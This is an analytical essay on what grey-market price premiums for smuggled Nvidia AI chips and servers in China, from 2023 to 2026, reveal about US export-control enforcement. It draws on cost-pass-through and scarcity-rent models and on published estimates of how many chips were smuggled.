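# Price premiums on smuggled Nvidia chips as a measure of export enforcement

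## How smuggled chips are priced and what a premium can measure

Since October 2022 the United States has barred exports to China of the most capable AI chips from Nvidia, the Californian company that dominates the market. Chinese buyers still get some of these chips through a grey market that operates inside China and in third countries. Sellers there have asked anything from roughly the American price to several times as much.

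Nobody has a reliable count of the chips smuggled into China, so their price is an attractive substitute measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, guessed in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) that hundreds of controlled chips, perhaps low thousands, would reach China that year, and it called its projections for later years highly uncertain. It also expected that action against smugglers would raise their costs even where it failed to stop them, so China would have to spend more to keep pace. If enforcement raises smugglers' costs and they pass those costs on, the gap between the Chinese and American prices should widen as enforcement improves, but several other things widen the gap too.

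### What the controls restrict

The US requires a licence to export chips above a set performance level to China, and officials rarely grant one, according to *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by the hardware-review outlet Gamers Nexus. The October 2022 rules covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with slower variants for China, and the Commerce Department extended the rules to those in October 2023. This also increased the incentive to smuggle, as the research institute Epoch AI points out. In April 2025 the department added a licence requirement for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits. Washington relaxed its stance on the H20 later that year and approved exports of the much stronger H200 in December, but Chinese customs officials then held H200s at the border, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering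 sourcing H200 chips from the black market* recounted. In 2026 the Commerce Department clarified that a company with its headquarters or parent in a restricted country needs a licence wherever it is registered, according to *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 快科技. A November 2026 rule also covers some chips that Chinese firms use remotely in foreign data centres.

Six Nvidia products appear in most reports of grey-market prices. The A100 dates from 2020 and the H100 from 2022, and the H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. The B200 and B300 belong to the next generation, Blackwell, and the B300 is the most powerful of the five data-centre chips. The sixth product, the RTX 5090, is a gaming card powerful enough to fall under export controls. Gaming cards matter because Chinese buyers short of dedicated AI chips have used them for AI work, as James (2026)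 reported in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. Data-centre chips are mostly sold in machines that hold eight, and "server" here means one such machine unless a price is clearly for a single chip.

### How a server reaches a Chinese buyer

A server with eight B300s has a factory price of about $550,000 in the United States, according to 财经杂志's *倒卖B300* (2026), a long report on the B300 trade in the Chinese business magazine Caijing. An authorised maker or distributor legally sells the server to a company in a country that may receive such machines, after asking who will use it and for what. If the company answers falsely and intends to pass the server on to China, the sale is the start of a diversion, which is the movement of a chip from its declared buyer or country to one that US export rules forbid.

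The server then changes hands several times. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, described a route from the United States through several intermediaries in Southeast Asia, especially in Malaysia and Thailand. People in the trade told the Chinese magazine 财经杂志 that nearly all servers enter the mainland through Hong Kong and Shenzhen. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a study by Harithas for another Washington think tank, divides this journey into four stages: procurement, evasion of customs controls, exit from a port, and transshipment. In Shenzhen, brokers help the owner find a data-centre operator or a reseller. One broker told the magazine that owners cannot easily tell a real customer from a competitor or an informer, so each extra broker gives the owner more protection. Another hoped for a fee of 5,000 dollars in cryptocurrency on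 each server, less than 1 percent of the machine's American price.

Sending the server on to China without a licence breaks US law, and other governments act against illegal exports too. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people over the illegal export of advanced servers. China has no matching ban. DIGITIMES reported that a company may import the server if it clears it through customs and pays the taxes, and the owner may then sell it like any other equipment. Because resale is legal inside China, where Gamers Nexus said "it's just a market," sellers are willing to quote prices to strangers and journalists. But an importer who lies to Chinese customs or evades the tax is breaking Chinese law, and 财经杂志 warned that people in the trade run legal risks on both sides.

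### The premium

The price premium is the grey-market price minus a reference price, divided by the reference price. The reference is what the same chip or server costs in a legal market, usually the United States. A server that sells for $550,000 in America and $1.1 million in Shenzhen has a premium of 100 percent. Press reports often give multiples instead, which are easy to confuse with premiums. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported asking prices of up to $3.4 million and a markup to between five and six times the US price, which is a premium of 400 to 500 percent.

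Trade economists use the same subtraction for legal goods. UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, teaches it as the "price-gap method", which uses the gap to estimate the tariff equivalent to a limit on quantity. By this method, a 100 percent premium is like a 100 percent tariff on the buyer. But unlike tariff revenue, which goes to a government, a smuggling premium may cover lost shipments, compensate people for taking risks, or be profit, and only the first two reflect the cost of smuggling.

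### Prices when smugglers compete

The usual account of how enforcement raises prices comes from research on illegal drugs. Reuter and Kleiman's "Risks and Prices" (1986) treated dealers as businesses that recover their costs. Caulkins and Reuter restated the argument in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (2010), where they write that enforcement acts almost like a tax. If the police consistently seize a third of all drugs, traffickers ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram they mean to deliver, and customers pay for the extra half kilogram. Traffickers also expect to be paid for the danger, much as miners and deep-sea divers earn more than construction workers.

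For one smuggled server the same reasoning gives:

P = (w + h)/(1 − s) + r

Here w is the purchase price, h is handling (freight, front companies, brokers), s is the share of shipments lost, and r is the payment per delivered server that smugglers require for the risk of prosecution. Dividing by 1 − s spreads the cost of lost servers over the ones that arrive. The diversion cost, P − w, is what it costs to get one more server past the controls.

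No reliable figures exist for h, s and r, so this example uses assumed values for them. It sets w at $550,000, based on the reported American price of a B300 server, h at $30,000 and r at $50,000. If smugglers lose 5 percent of shipments, dividing the $580,000 total of w and h by 0.95 gives about $610,500. Adding r, the payment for risk, brings the server's price to about $660,000, a premium of 20 percent. If they lose 25 percent, dividing by 0.75 gives about $773,000, and the price rises to about $823,000, a premium of 50 percent.

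Most of that increase pays for replacement hardware. In the second case, diversion costs $273,000 a server, of which $193,000 replaces machines that never arrived. Caulkins and Reuter estimate that growing and refining account for less than 1 percent of cocaine's retail price, so a seizure near the source destroys very little value. A server, by contrast, has most of its value when it leaves the factory, so losing one is expensive anywhere along the route.

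The example makes the questionable assumption that r stays at $50,000 while losses rise fivefold, which implies that smugglers who lose many more shipments face no greater risk of prison. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) derives a formula of the same form in which the payment for risk does depend on losses. The payment is sF/(1 − s), where F is the punishment, expressed in money, that a smuggler suffers for each unit caught. For r to be $50,000 when s is 5 percent, F has to be $950,000 a server. If F stays the same and losses rise to 25 percent, r grows to about $317,000. The server then sells for $1.09 million, a premium of 98 percent, which is nearly twice the premium in the simpler version.

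| Share of shipments lost | Price with r fixed at $50,000 | Premium | Price with a $950,000 penalty per lost server | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $660,500 | 20% | $660,500 | 20% |
| 25% | $823,300 | 50% | $1,090,000 | 98% |
| 45% | $1,104,500 | 101% | $1,831,800 | 233% |

Which price is more accurate depends on who stops the shipment and what happens next. If a customs officer impounds a crate in a transit country, the smugglers lose the crate, but perhaps no one goes to jail. An arrest in California can hurt them far more than losing the hardware. Seizures and prosecutions are separate enforcement tools, and a premium of 100 percent could come from many seizures or from a moderate number of both.

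The formula also implies that a rich smuggler is weak evidence of excess profit. Caulkins and Reuter imagine dealers who each face a 50% chance of a prison term they would accept only for $500,000, so each adds $250,000 to what they charge. Half keep the money and stay free, while the other half go to prison for less than they would have asked. The dealers gain nothing on average, but anyone who met only the free ones would think the trade was very profitable. Becker and colleagues similarly argue that harsher punishment increases the profits of those who escape it, since everyone can charge the higher price but only a few are punished.

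### Prices when few servers get through

All of this assumes that more servers would arrive if the price rose a little above cost, which is doubtful for AI hardware. Smugglers must first buy the servers from a small number of authorised sellers, who screen their customers and often have too little stock for the legitimate ones. In the extreme case, a fixed number of servers gets through each month whatever the price. Smugglers then charge what buyers will pay, and the part of the price above cost is a scarcity rent.

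If 100 servers arrive in a month and the hundredth-highest bidder will pay up to $1.1 million, the price is $1.1 million. With losses of 5 percent and the other assumptions as before, each server costs $660,000 to deliver, leaving a rent of $440,000. If losses rise to 25 percent but smugglers send enough extra servers that 100 still arrive, the cost rises to $823,000 and the rent falls to $277,000, but the price stays the same. A surge in demand could push the price to $1.5 million even if enforcement did not change.

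Enforcement can still raise the price in such a market by reducing the number of servers that arrive. If 80 get through instead of 100, the eightieth-keenest buyer sets the price, and he will pay more than the hundredth. The controls are then more effective than before, but the remaining sellers collect the increase as rent, and the cost of moving a server may not have changed. Because the premium can rise without any change in diversion cost, it is hard to use as a measure of that cost.

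Real markets lie between unlimited entry and a fixed supply. Becker and colleagues show that the less supply responds to price, the less a given increase in smugglers' costs raises the price. Their equations imply that an extra dollar of cost per unit adds e/(e + d) dollars to the price, where e is the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises 1 percent, and d is the percentage by which demand falls. Buyers pay the whole dollar with unlimited entry, where e is infinite, and sellers bear it all with a fixed supply, where e is zero. If e and d are equal, buyers and sellers each bear fifty cents.

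An observer with only one price cannot tell which of these markets it came from. A server at $823,000 may come from a market with no rent in which smugglers lose a quarter of their shipments, or from one in which they lose a twentieth and keep $163,000 as rent. The price does set an upper limit on the cost of diversion, because sellers must cover their costs to stay in business. Over time, that cost cannot exceed the difference between the grey-market price and what the smuggler paid for the server, though it may be much lower.

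Even as a ceiling on smuggling costs, the premium is imperfect. It reflects only servers that arrive, so it leaves out the cost of routes too dangerous for anyone to use. Traders holding stock in a falling market may also sell below cost for a while. When B300s are scarce everywhere, a front company in Malaysia may pay well over the US price, and a premium measured against the US price then includes the effect of a shortage unrelated to smuggling. The border gap, which is the price inside China minus the price of the same hardware in the third country it would leave from, removes that effect, but calculating it requires a recorded third-country price.

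Several price observations over time are more useful than one. Caulkins and Reuter concede that the cost-based theory describes the long run and that a shock can push a price far from the level it predicts for a while, as with oil at $147 a barrel in July 2008. High rents should attract newcomers, and if they bring more goods, the price falls back towards cost. The B300 trade has attracted plenty of newcomers. 财经杂志 found former restaurant owners, gold dealers, bitcoin miners and beauty-salon owners among the would-be brokers. One broker, tipped off that the owner of some B300s was staying at a Shenzhen hotel, found forty or fifty other brokers waiting outside. These new brokers add no servers, which suggests that the bottleneck is further up the chain, where the machines leave authorised hands, and rents last in that situation.

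The same report contains some direct evidence of a large rent. Quotes in Shenzhen for a B300 server for immediate delivery passed 15 million yuan in September 2026. A purchase contract shown to the magazine on 8 September priced one at 10.3 million yuan for delivery in four to eight weeks. Both servers have to take much the same route past the same controls. If the seller who offered the contract expected to cover his costs, then at least 4.7 million yuan of the higher price, about $700,000, paid for immediate delivery and not for getting the server into China.

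The inference is uncertain because forward sellers break their promises. A broker gave the example of an owner who agrees to deliver a server for 7 million yuan and finds, when it arrives, that the spot price is 13 million. He can pay the buyer a 30 percent penalty, sell to somebody else and still come out three to four million yuan ahead. A buyer who expects this will pay less for a forward contract, and a seller who plans to default can sign at a price below his costs. Some of the gap between the forward and spot prices is therefore a discount for unreliable sellers, but nobody has the data to say how much.

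### What else enters a quoted price

China levies a 13 percent value-added tax on imports of ordinary goods. With that tax, a B300 server would cost $621,500 in Shenzhen, a premium of 13 percent, even if smuggling it involved no handling cost, risk or profit. Adding the tax to the first worked example raises the price from $660,500 to about $746,000 and the premium from 20 percent to 36 percent. Whether a quote includes the tax is often unclear. The September contract did include it, and the 10.3 million yuan price would be about 9.1 million without the tax. In a deal for AMD servers the same month, the seller would bear only 10 percent in tax, and the parties haggled over the rest.

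The choice of reference price and exchange rate can matter more than the tax. In June 2026 快科技 put a B300 server at over 8 million yuan, converted that to $1.1 million, and compared it with an American price of about $400,000. Those figures give a premium of 175 percent. The premium falls to 100 percent if the reference is the $550,000 that 财经杂志 gave as the American factory price. The technology site's conversion implies almost 7.3 yuan to the dollar, while the magazine's figures for August to October imply about 6.7. At 6.7 the same 8 million yuan is $1.19 million, and the two premiums become 199 and 117 percent. The same quote therefore yields premiums ranging from 100 to 199 percent. James converted the same 600,000 yuan for an A100 server to both $82,000 and $67,000 in a single article. Other reports use a different kind of reference price. The 50 percent premium on H200 servers that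 Tom's Hardware relayed was over Nvidia's official price in China.

A diverted server is also a worse product. 快科技 reported that Nvidia has said it will not provide service or technical support for B300 systems that reach restricted destinations. Where smugglers' costs set the price, the lack of support reduces demand but not the price, because the smuggler paid the full American price for the server. Where scarcity sets the price, the lack of support lowers what buyers will pay. In both cases, the buyer bears the cost of repairs, spare parts and idle machines, which the quoted price doesn't include. A premium can therefore understate what the controls cost the buyer even while it overstates what smuggling costs.

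A premium can reflect Chinese enforcement as well as American. James linked the price jump of June 2026 to both a crackdown on smuggling and a freeze at customs. When Chinese officials hold up shipments, for whatever reason, fewer servers reach the market and the price rises, just as it would after an arrest in the United States. The Commerce Department therefore shouldn't get credit for the whole increase.

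Finally, most reported prices are asking prices, which sellers may never have received. The broker outside the hotel spent nearly two months in Shenzhen without closing a sale. One would-be customer sent him forged records of large transactions, and another stopped replying when he asked for proof of funds. He came closest to a deal with a seller who had one B300 in a warehouse near the Futian border crossing, but the seller would only sell it to a buyer who also committed to eight more for later delivery, and the broker wanted just one. Several intermediaries can also offer the same machine at once, each adding his own margin, so a journalist who collects their quotes may count one server several times.

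## From double prices in 2023 to cheap rentals in 2024

The first price reports, which cover the A100 and the H100, are out of date but still matter because within fifteen months they supported opposite conclusions about the controls. In June 2023 an A100 cost twice the usual price in Shenzhen, but in September 2024 small Chinese firms were renting A100s out for less than American ones did. Chinese rents have since risen sharply, and The Next Web (2026) reported short-term contracts for a B300 server at up to 190,000 yuan a month.

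### The Reuters survey of June 2023

Ye, Kirton and Lin (2023) interviewed ten vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China for the Reuters article *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips*. Two of them, in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics district, offered A100s at $20,000 each, double the usual price. The co-founder of a Hong Kong startup wanted two to four cards and received quotes of HK$150,000 ($19,150) from two vendors, who told him to expect no warranty or support.

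The vendors said they could easily get A100s, but only in small numbers. Some of their stock was surplus that reached the market after Nvidia shipped large quantities to big American firms. The rest came through companies registered in places such as India, Taiwan and Singapore. Only one of the ten vendors could supply H100s, which had been on the market since March. One research firm estimated that a model like OpenAI's GPT needed more than 30,000 A100s, far more than these vendors could deliver.

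The Commerce Department told Reuters that the controls had made a "substantial impact" on China's access to high-end chips. It called reports of illicit buying "not a surprise" and said it investigates allegations. Charlie Chai, an analyst in Shanghai, thought Washington was probably not too bothered by small sales and would enforce the rules strictly only if China became a greater threat. If he was right, smuggled chips carried a 100 percent premium even though enforcement was light.

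The price of the A800, a slowed-down A100 for the Chinese market that Chinese firms could still import legally, supports that view. Six weeks before the Reuters report, Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Downgraded A800 GPU For China Hits Retail For 100,000 RMB* (2023) put its retail price at about $15,000. Buyers were therefore paying 50 percent more than the usual A100 price for a legal but slightly worse chip. If an A100 for quick delivery also cost $15,000 outside China that spring, smuggling accounted for at most $5,000 of the $20,000.

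This comparison is rough because the A800's price may have included Chinese tax. The ban on the A100 also pushed buyers towards the A800, so the controls probably raised its price too, through a shortage that didn't depend on catching smugglers. Later in 2023 the A800 rose 20 percent almost overnight, to 110,000 yuan, on rumours that Washington would restrict it as well. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs Are Selling for up to $70,000 in China*, some quotes for the H800, the legal version of the H100, reached 500,000 yuan.

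### Six dollars an hour

The October 2023 rules ended legal sales of both variants, and H100 prices rose and then fell back. *China Bypasses Restrictions to Acquire NVIDIA Chips* (2024), by the market-research firm TrendForce, summarises a Financial Times investigation from September 2024. It reports that an H100 server cost as much as 3.2 million yuan after the new rules. The price then dropped to about 2.5 million yuan as supply constraints eased, although the rules were still in force. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H100 GPU black market prices drop in China* gave Nvidia's official price as $280,000 to $300,000. At that article's exchange rate of roughly 7.14 yuan to the dollar, the premium over the official price fell from 49–60 percent to 17–25 percent.

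More surprisingly, the investigation found that four small Chinese cloud companies charged about $6 an hour to rent an A100 server over the internet, while similar American services charged about $10. By this measure, the premium was minus 40 percent.

| Date | Item | Chinese price | Reference price | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | A800 card (legal) | $15,000 | $10,000 (A100) | 50% |
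| June 2023 | A100 card | $20,000 | $10,000 | 100% |
| After October 2023 | H100 server | 3.2 million yuan (about $448,000) | $280,000–300,000 | 49–60% |
| September 2024 | H100 server | 2.5 million yuan (about $350,000) | $280,000–300,000 | 17–25% |
| September 2024 | A100 server, per hour | $6 | $10 | −40% |

Industry sources told the Financial Times that the low rents might reflect a plentiful supply of Nvidia chips. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* cited the rents and the open advertising of banned chips, and concluded that the controls had gaping holes.

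Large cloud companies charged similar prices in China and the United States. Alibaba and ByteDance, which were reluctant to use smuggled chips, charged $12 to $24 an hour, two to four times as much as the small Chinese firms. They were selling stability and security as well as computing time. After discounts, their rates were similar to the $15 to $32 charged by Amazon's cloud business, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China*.

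### What a rent can measure

Rent can serve as a second measure of the premium because owners hope to earn back what they paid for a server. Leaving out interest and resale value, the hourly rent at which an owner breaks even is:

R = K/(8,760 × L × u) + c

K is the purchase price, L is the server's useful life in years, u is the share of hours it is rented, and c is the running cost per hour. There are 8,760 hours in a year. Suppose that in both countries a server lasts four years, is rented 70 percent of the time and costs $1.50 an hour to run. A rent of $10 an hour then covers a purchase price of about $208,000, and a rent of $6 an hour covers about $110,000. On these assumptions, the Chinese owner paid 47 percent less for the server.

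Rents have some practical advantages over sale quotes. Vendors warned in 2023 that sellers often passed off refurbished chips as A100s, but a customer who pays by the hour can stop renting a bad machine after an hour. A cloud company also needs working hardware to stay in business, whereas a broker can quote a price without having any chips.

In September 2024, however, H100s sold in China for more than Nvidia's official price, and A100s sold for slightly more than they did abroad. If Chinese buyers paid more for the hardware while some landlords charged less for its use, then either L, u and c differed between the countries or the landlords weren't recovering the price of a new server. In both cases, the rent is a poor guide to what smugglers charged.

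### Estimating how many chips arrived

Low prices are better evidence that smuggling was easy if many chips were arriving. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate is that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a plausible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Center for a New American Security working paper, 2025). In 2023 they had given a 50 percent chance that smuggling in 2024 would exceed 12,500 chips, so their median estimate rose about elevenfold.

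Grunewald and Fist used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each unknown quantity from a range and records the resulting totals. In their main smuggling route, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries. They calculated the total for this route by multiplying the number of vendors by each vendor's sales. Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market* (2024) reported that a Wall Street Journal investigation had found more than 70 distributors advertising openly, and the reporters verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist allowed for 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month.

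The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month per vendor, which multiply to roughly 118,000 chips a year. The lowest values give under 8,000, and the highest give 1.8 million. The estimate depends most on sales per vendor. Grunewald and Fist calculated from news reports that an average vendor sold about 200 chips a year, which is the bottom of their range. With that figure, 75 vendors would sell only 15,000 chips. They went much higher because journalists had also described single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips, and because news reports may have missed the most professional smugglers. The first reason is sound. The second is reasonable, but it means that much of the estimate rests on sales nobody has observed.

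The other route uses real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia as fronts. The model assumes one to ten of them, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent. Grunewald and Fist thought there was a 20 percent chance that smugglers used both routes on a large scale, a 75 percent chance that they used only the first, and a 5 percent chance that the whole framework was wrong. The second route mainly raises the upper end of the range.

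Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites for H100s and H200s and found 132 listings, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. Applying these averages to all 132 listings gives 98,400 chips, close to the paper's total of around 100,000. But stock figures were available on only one site, and some sellers there may have exaggerated. Grunewald and Fist warned that some listings were probably fake, and they treated the search mainly as evidence that the market existed.

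A later estimate by Epoch AI put the 2024 total at 169,000 chips, with a 90 percent interval of 66,000 to 440,000. This estimate is only partly independent, because half of Epoch AI's model reuses Grunewald and Fist's ranges for vendors and sales. The other half draws on indictments and reports of missing hardware. Smugglers probably moved tens of thousands of chips in 2024, and more than 100,000 is plausible, but these models are too imprecise to show whether the true figure was 60,000 or 300,000.

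### Other reasons for low rents

The $6 rent was for A100s, whose presence in China is weaker evidence of smuggling than that of later chips. Many of the A100s for rent may never have been smuggled, because Nvidia had sold the chip in China before the controls. *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (McGregor, 2022) reported that, when the ban came, Nvidia said it could lose up to $400 million in Chinese sales. The Reuters article specified that this was for a single quarter. At $10,000 a card, $400 million would buy 40,000 A100s. Some of the money would have been for other products, but a few quarters of such sales could still supply many small cloud companies. Grunewald and Fist excluded A100s from their search and looked only for chips launched after the controls began.

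An owner who had bought early could also afford to charge less. With running costs of $1.50 an hour, a server rented at $6 an hour earns $4.50, or about $39,000 a year if it is never idle. At that rate, eight cards bought at the pre-ban price of $10,000 each pay for themselves in about two years, and eight bought at the 2023 grey-market price take about four. Few people would have paid $20,000 each for smuggled A100s to rent them out on those terms. Once a server is installed, though, its owner does better to accept any rent above the running cost than to leave it idle, whatever he paid for the cards.

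That makes rents very sensitive to a glut, and China was building too many data centres. Companies and local governments announced more than 500 data-centre projects between late 2023 and early 2024, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*. AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), citing MIT Technology Review, relayed Chinese press accounts that up to 80 percent of the new computing capacity stood unused by March 2025. The monthly rent for an H100 server fell from a high of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000, TechSpot reported, and some owners left their machines off because running them would have lost money.

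H100 rents fell 58 percent from their peak, while the server's sale price fell 22 percent, though the two peaks may not have coincided. Before running costs, rent covered the price of a server in 18 months at the higher figures and in 33 months at the lower ones. Rents evidently followed demand for computing inside China much more closely than the cost of bringing in another server.

AIwire and Sixth Tone both blamed the glut partly on DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that needed much less computing power than its rivals. But R1 came out in January 2025, so it can't have lowered rents the previous September. The building boom did come earlier. Only about a tenth of the more than 140 companies that registered in 2024 to build large models were still active at the end of the year. Demand was probably weakening by the time of the Financial Times comparison, though nobody has published vacancy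 rates for that month.

Smugglers probably supplied only a small part of the chips behind the glut. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up 10 percent of the computing capacity China acquired in 2024 for training models and 6 percent of the capacity it acquired for running them, with upper bounds of 40 and 30 percent. Legal imports included about a million H20s that year, and Tencent and Alibaba had bought A800s and H800s in 2023. A customer who can rent an A800 server will not pay much more for an A100 server, however it entered the country.

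Lower operating costs explain less of the $4 gap. If a server and its cooling draw 10 kilowatts and American electricity costs 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, power costs $1.20 an hour, so even free electricity in China would close only 30 percent of the gap. Cheaper staff, buildings and customer support could close more of it, and the much higher prices at Alibaba and ByteDance suggest that service is a large part of what customers pay for. Subsidies may also have mattered, since many investors in the new data centres were after state money or cheap loans and could tolerate rents that didn't cover their costs.

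### What the H100 prices still imply

The A100 rents are therefore weak evidence about enforcement. H100 sale prices are stronger evidence, because the H100 went on sale after the controls began and there was no legal stock from before the ban. Its premium fell while smuggling almost certainly grew. Allen said in written testimony to the House science committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023. Industry sources told him that large H100 operations were running by early 2024. If a collapse in Chinese demand alone had lowered the price, fewer chips would have arrived. More arrived, so supply to the grey market must have expanded.

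Lax enforcement may not have caused that expansion, since Nvidia was making more H100s and front companies could buy them more easily as the worldwide shortage eased. But enforcement clearly didn't prevent it, and the price limits how much enforcement can have cost the smugglers. A server at 2.5 million yuan sold for $50,000 to $70,000 more than the official price, and if the quote included China's 13 percent tax, the seller kept only $10,000 to $30,000 of that. By the cost formula for smuggled servers, a smuggler who paid $290,000 and sold for $350,000 could lose at most about 17 percent of his shipments before losing money, even with no other expenses. If he had to pay the tax, the limit would be about 6 percent.

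A smuggler who bought below the official price could have survived higher losses, and some sellers may have been clearing stock in a falling market. Even so, in 2024 the controls probably added less than a quarter to the price of a diverted H100 server. Low staffing also suggests that enforcement was weak. Grunewald and Fist found that a single American export control officer was responsible for investigations, inspections and outreach across all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

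## Two premiums of 50 percent: B200 servers in 2025 and H200 servers in early 2026

In September 2024, an H100 server sold in China for 17 to 25 percent above the official price. By July 2025, Chinese buyers were paying a premium of about 50 percent for the newer B200, and in January 2026 a reseller quoted H200 servers at a 50 percent premium too. The two 50 percent figures use different reference prices, so they can't be compared directly. Chinese customs officers also probably contributed more to the second premium than American enforcement did.

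### A billion dollars of chips in three months

Wu and Olcott (2025), in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, estimated for the Financial Times that Chinese distributors sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia processors in the three months between April 2025, when Washington stopped sales of the H20, and mid-July, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that they could resume. They read dozens of sales contracts, checked company filings and interviewed people with direct knowledge of the deals. Contracts record agreed prices, so they are better evidence than the quotes Reuters collected in 2023, though the $1 billion total is still an estimate.

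The B200 was the most popular chip. Distributors sold it in servers of eight, ready to plug into a data centre. In mid-May, when these servers first arrived in large numbers, they cost more than 4 million yuan. By late July the price was 3 to 3.5 million yuan, or about $419,000 to $489,000, which Wu and Olcott put at roughly 50 percent above the average American price for similar products. They did not give the American price, but the middle of their range implies about $303,000. Relative to that price, the mid-May premium was at least 85 percent.

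One of the largest sellers was a company from Anhui province whose name translates as "Gate of the Era". Its owners founded it in February 2025, as speculation grew that Washington would ban the H20. From mid-May it obtained at least two shipments of a few hundred servers each, and it and its affiliates sold close to $400 million worth of servers. At the July price, that is about 880 servers, or 7,000 chips. When the reporters visited its registered office, in a government-run industrial park for cryptography companies, no representative was available.

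Buyers could often check a machine before paying and take it away the same day. One distributor, who compared the trade to a seafood market, said there was no shortage.

### Why the price fell after the rules tightened

The April rule extended the controls to the H20, which removed a legal alternative to smuggled B200s. It didn't make B200s any harder to smuggle, because the US already barred their sale to China. According to Epoch AI, China imported almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's launch in 2024 and the ban, or more than $3 billion a quarter. The grey market's $1 billion in three months was less than a third of that, so B200 prices could have risen even if only a small share of H20 customers switched to smuggled B200s.

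High prices then attracted new suppliers such as Gate of the Era. They brought in hundreds of machines, and the price of a B200 server dropped by at least 500,000 yuan in about ten weeks.

The H20's return also reduced demand. Several distributors told Wu and Olcott that sales of B200s and other restricted chips fell noticeably after Huang's announcement. If extra supply alone had lowered the price, sales should have risen. More likely, extra supply lowered the price from May to mid-July, and weaker demand lowered it further in the last week or so. The B200's successor, the B300, may also have contributed, since some distributors were already advertising future stock of it.

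The price fell even though buyers were rushing to order before new rules took effect, which should have raised it immediately. Malaysia tightened its controls on shipments of AI chips that July, and the Commerce Department was discussing new restrictions on exports to Thailand.

Nothing obvious made smuggling cheaper during those ten weeks, and sellers were presumably still covering their costs in July. If so, most of the $70,000 to $140,000 price drop was a loss of scarcity rent that sellers had been earning in May. This would be wrong if B200s also became much cheaper outside China, or if sellers were clearing stock at a loss.

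A smuggler who bought a server for $303,000 and sold it at the July price of $454,000, the middle of the range, had $151,000 to cover everything else, or about $99,000 if the quote included China's 13 percent tax. With no other expenses, he could have lost a third of his shipments before losing money, or a quarter if he had to pay the tax. For an H100 server in September 2024, the limits were 17 percent without the tax and 6 percent with it. Enforcement may therefore have cost smugglers more in 2025 than in 2024, or they may just have made more profit.

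A Chinese data-centre operator told Wu and Olcott that the controls wouldn't keep Nvidia's best products out and created "just inefficiency and huge profits for the risk-taking middlemen." The fall in price supports his claim about profits, at least for May. But as a customer, he has reason to think that middlemen overcharge, and some of what he calls profit compensates them for risking prison.

He also leaves out one way the controls lower the premium. The leading Chinese AI companies operate abroad and could not buy B200s without breaking American rules, and Nvidia would not have supported the machines. The main buyers were data-centre operators who rent out computing power, smaller companies in technology, finance and health care, and firms that Washington had barred from buying any Nvidia chips. If the controls deter the richest bidders, sellers have to accept less from the rest, and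 the premium is smaller because the controls work.

### How much hardware got through

In April 2026 Epoch AI's median estimate was that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The comparison is based on 8-bit operations per second, so a B200 counts as more than one H100. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

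Epoch AI combined two estimates. One starts from the places where chips leave the legal supply chain. The researchers listed indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed, and arrived at about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90 percent of that computing power. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting servers. In the other, chips appear to be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. The researchers then lowered the total for allegations that may be false and for chips that may never have reached China, and raised it for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

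The adjustment for unnoticed smuggling matters most. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had detected between 10 and 80 percent of diverted chips, with a median of 25 percent. Each detected chip represents four diverted chips at the median rate and ten at 10 percent. The researchers had no direct evidence for this rate, so they drew on estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

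Smugglers may lose less than a quarter of their shipments even when the detection rate is 25 percent because, as Epoch AI points out, catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier deliveries that reached their buyers. In the cost formula for a smuggled server, this kind of detection raises r, the payment for the risk of prosecution, but not s, the share of shipments lost.

Epoch AI's other estimate multiplies the number of vendors inside China by the chips each one sells, like Grunewald and Fist's estimate for 2024. For 2025 the researchers allowed for 20 to 200 vendors, mostly selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. They raised the upper end to 40,000 for the months of the H20 ban because of the Financial Times's findings about Gate of the Era. They also assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such vendors and scaled up the total to include the rest.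 The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents.

The researchers combined the two estimates by repeatedly drawing one value from each and averaging the pair. This produced a narrower interval than either method had alone, with a lower bound of 290,000, compared with 180,000 and 230,000 for the separate methods. Averaging reduces error well when the errors are independent, but both methods rely heavily on investigative journalism, and some of the reports may cover the same chips, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

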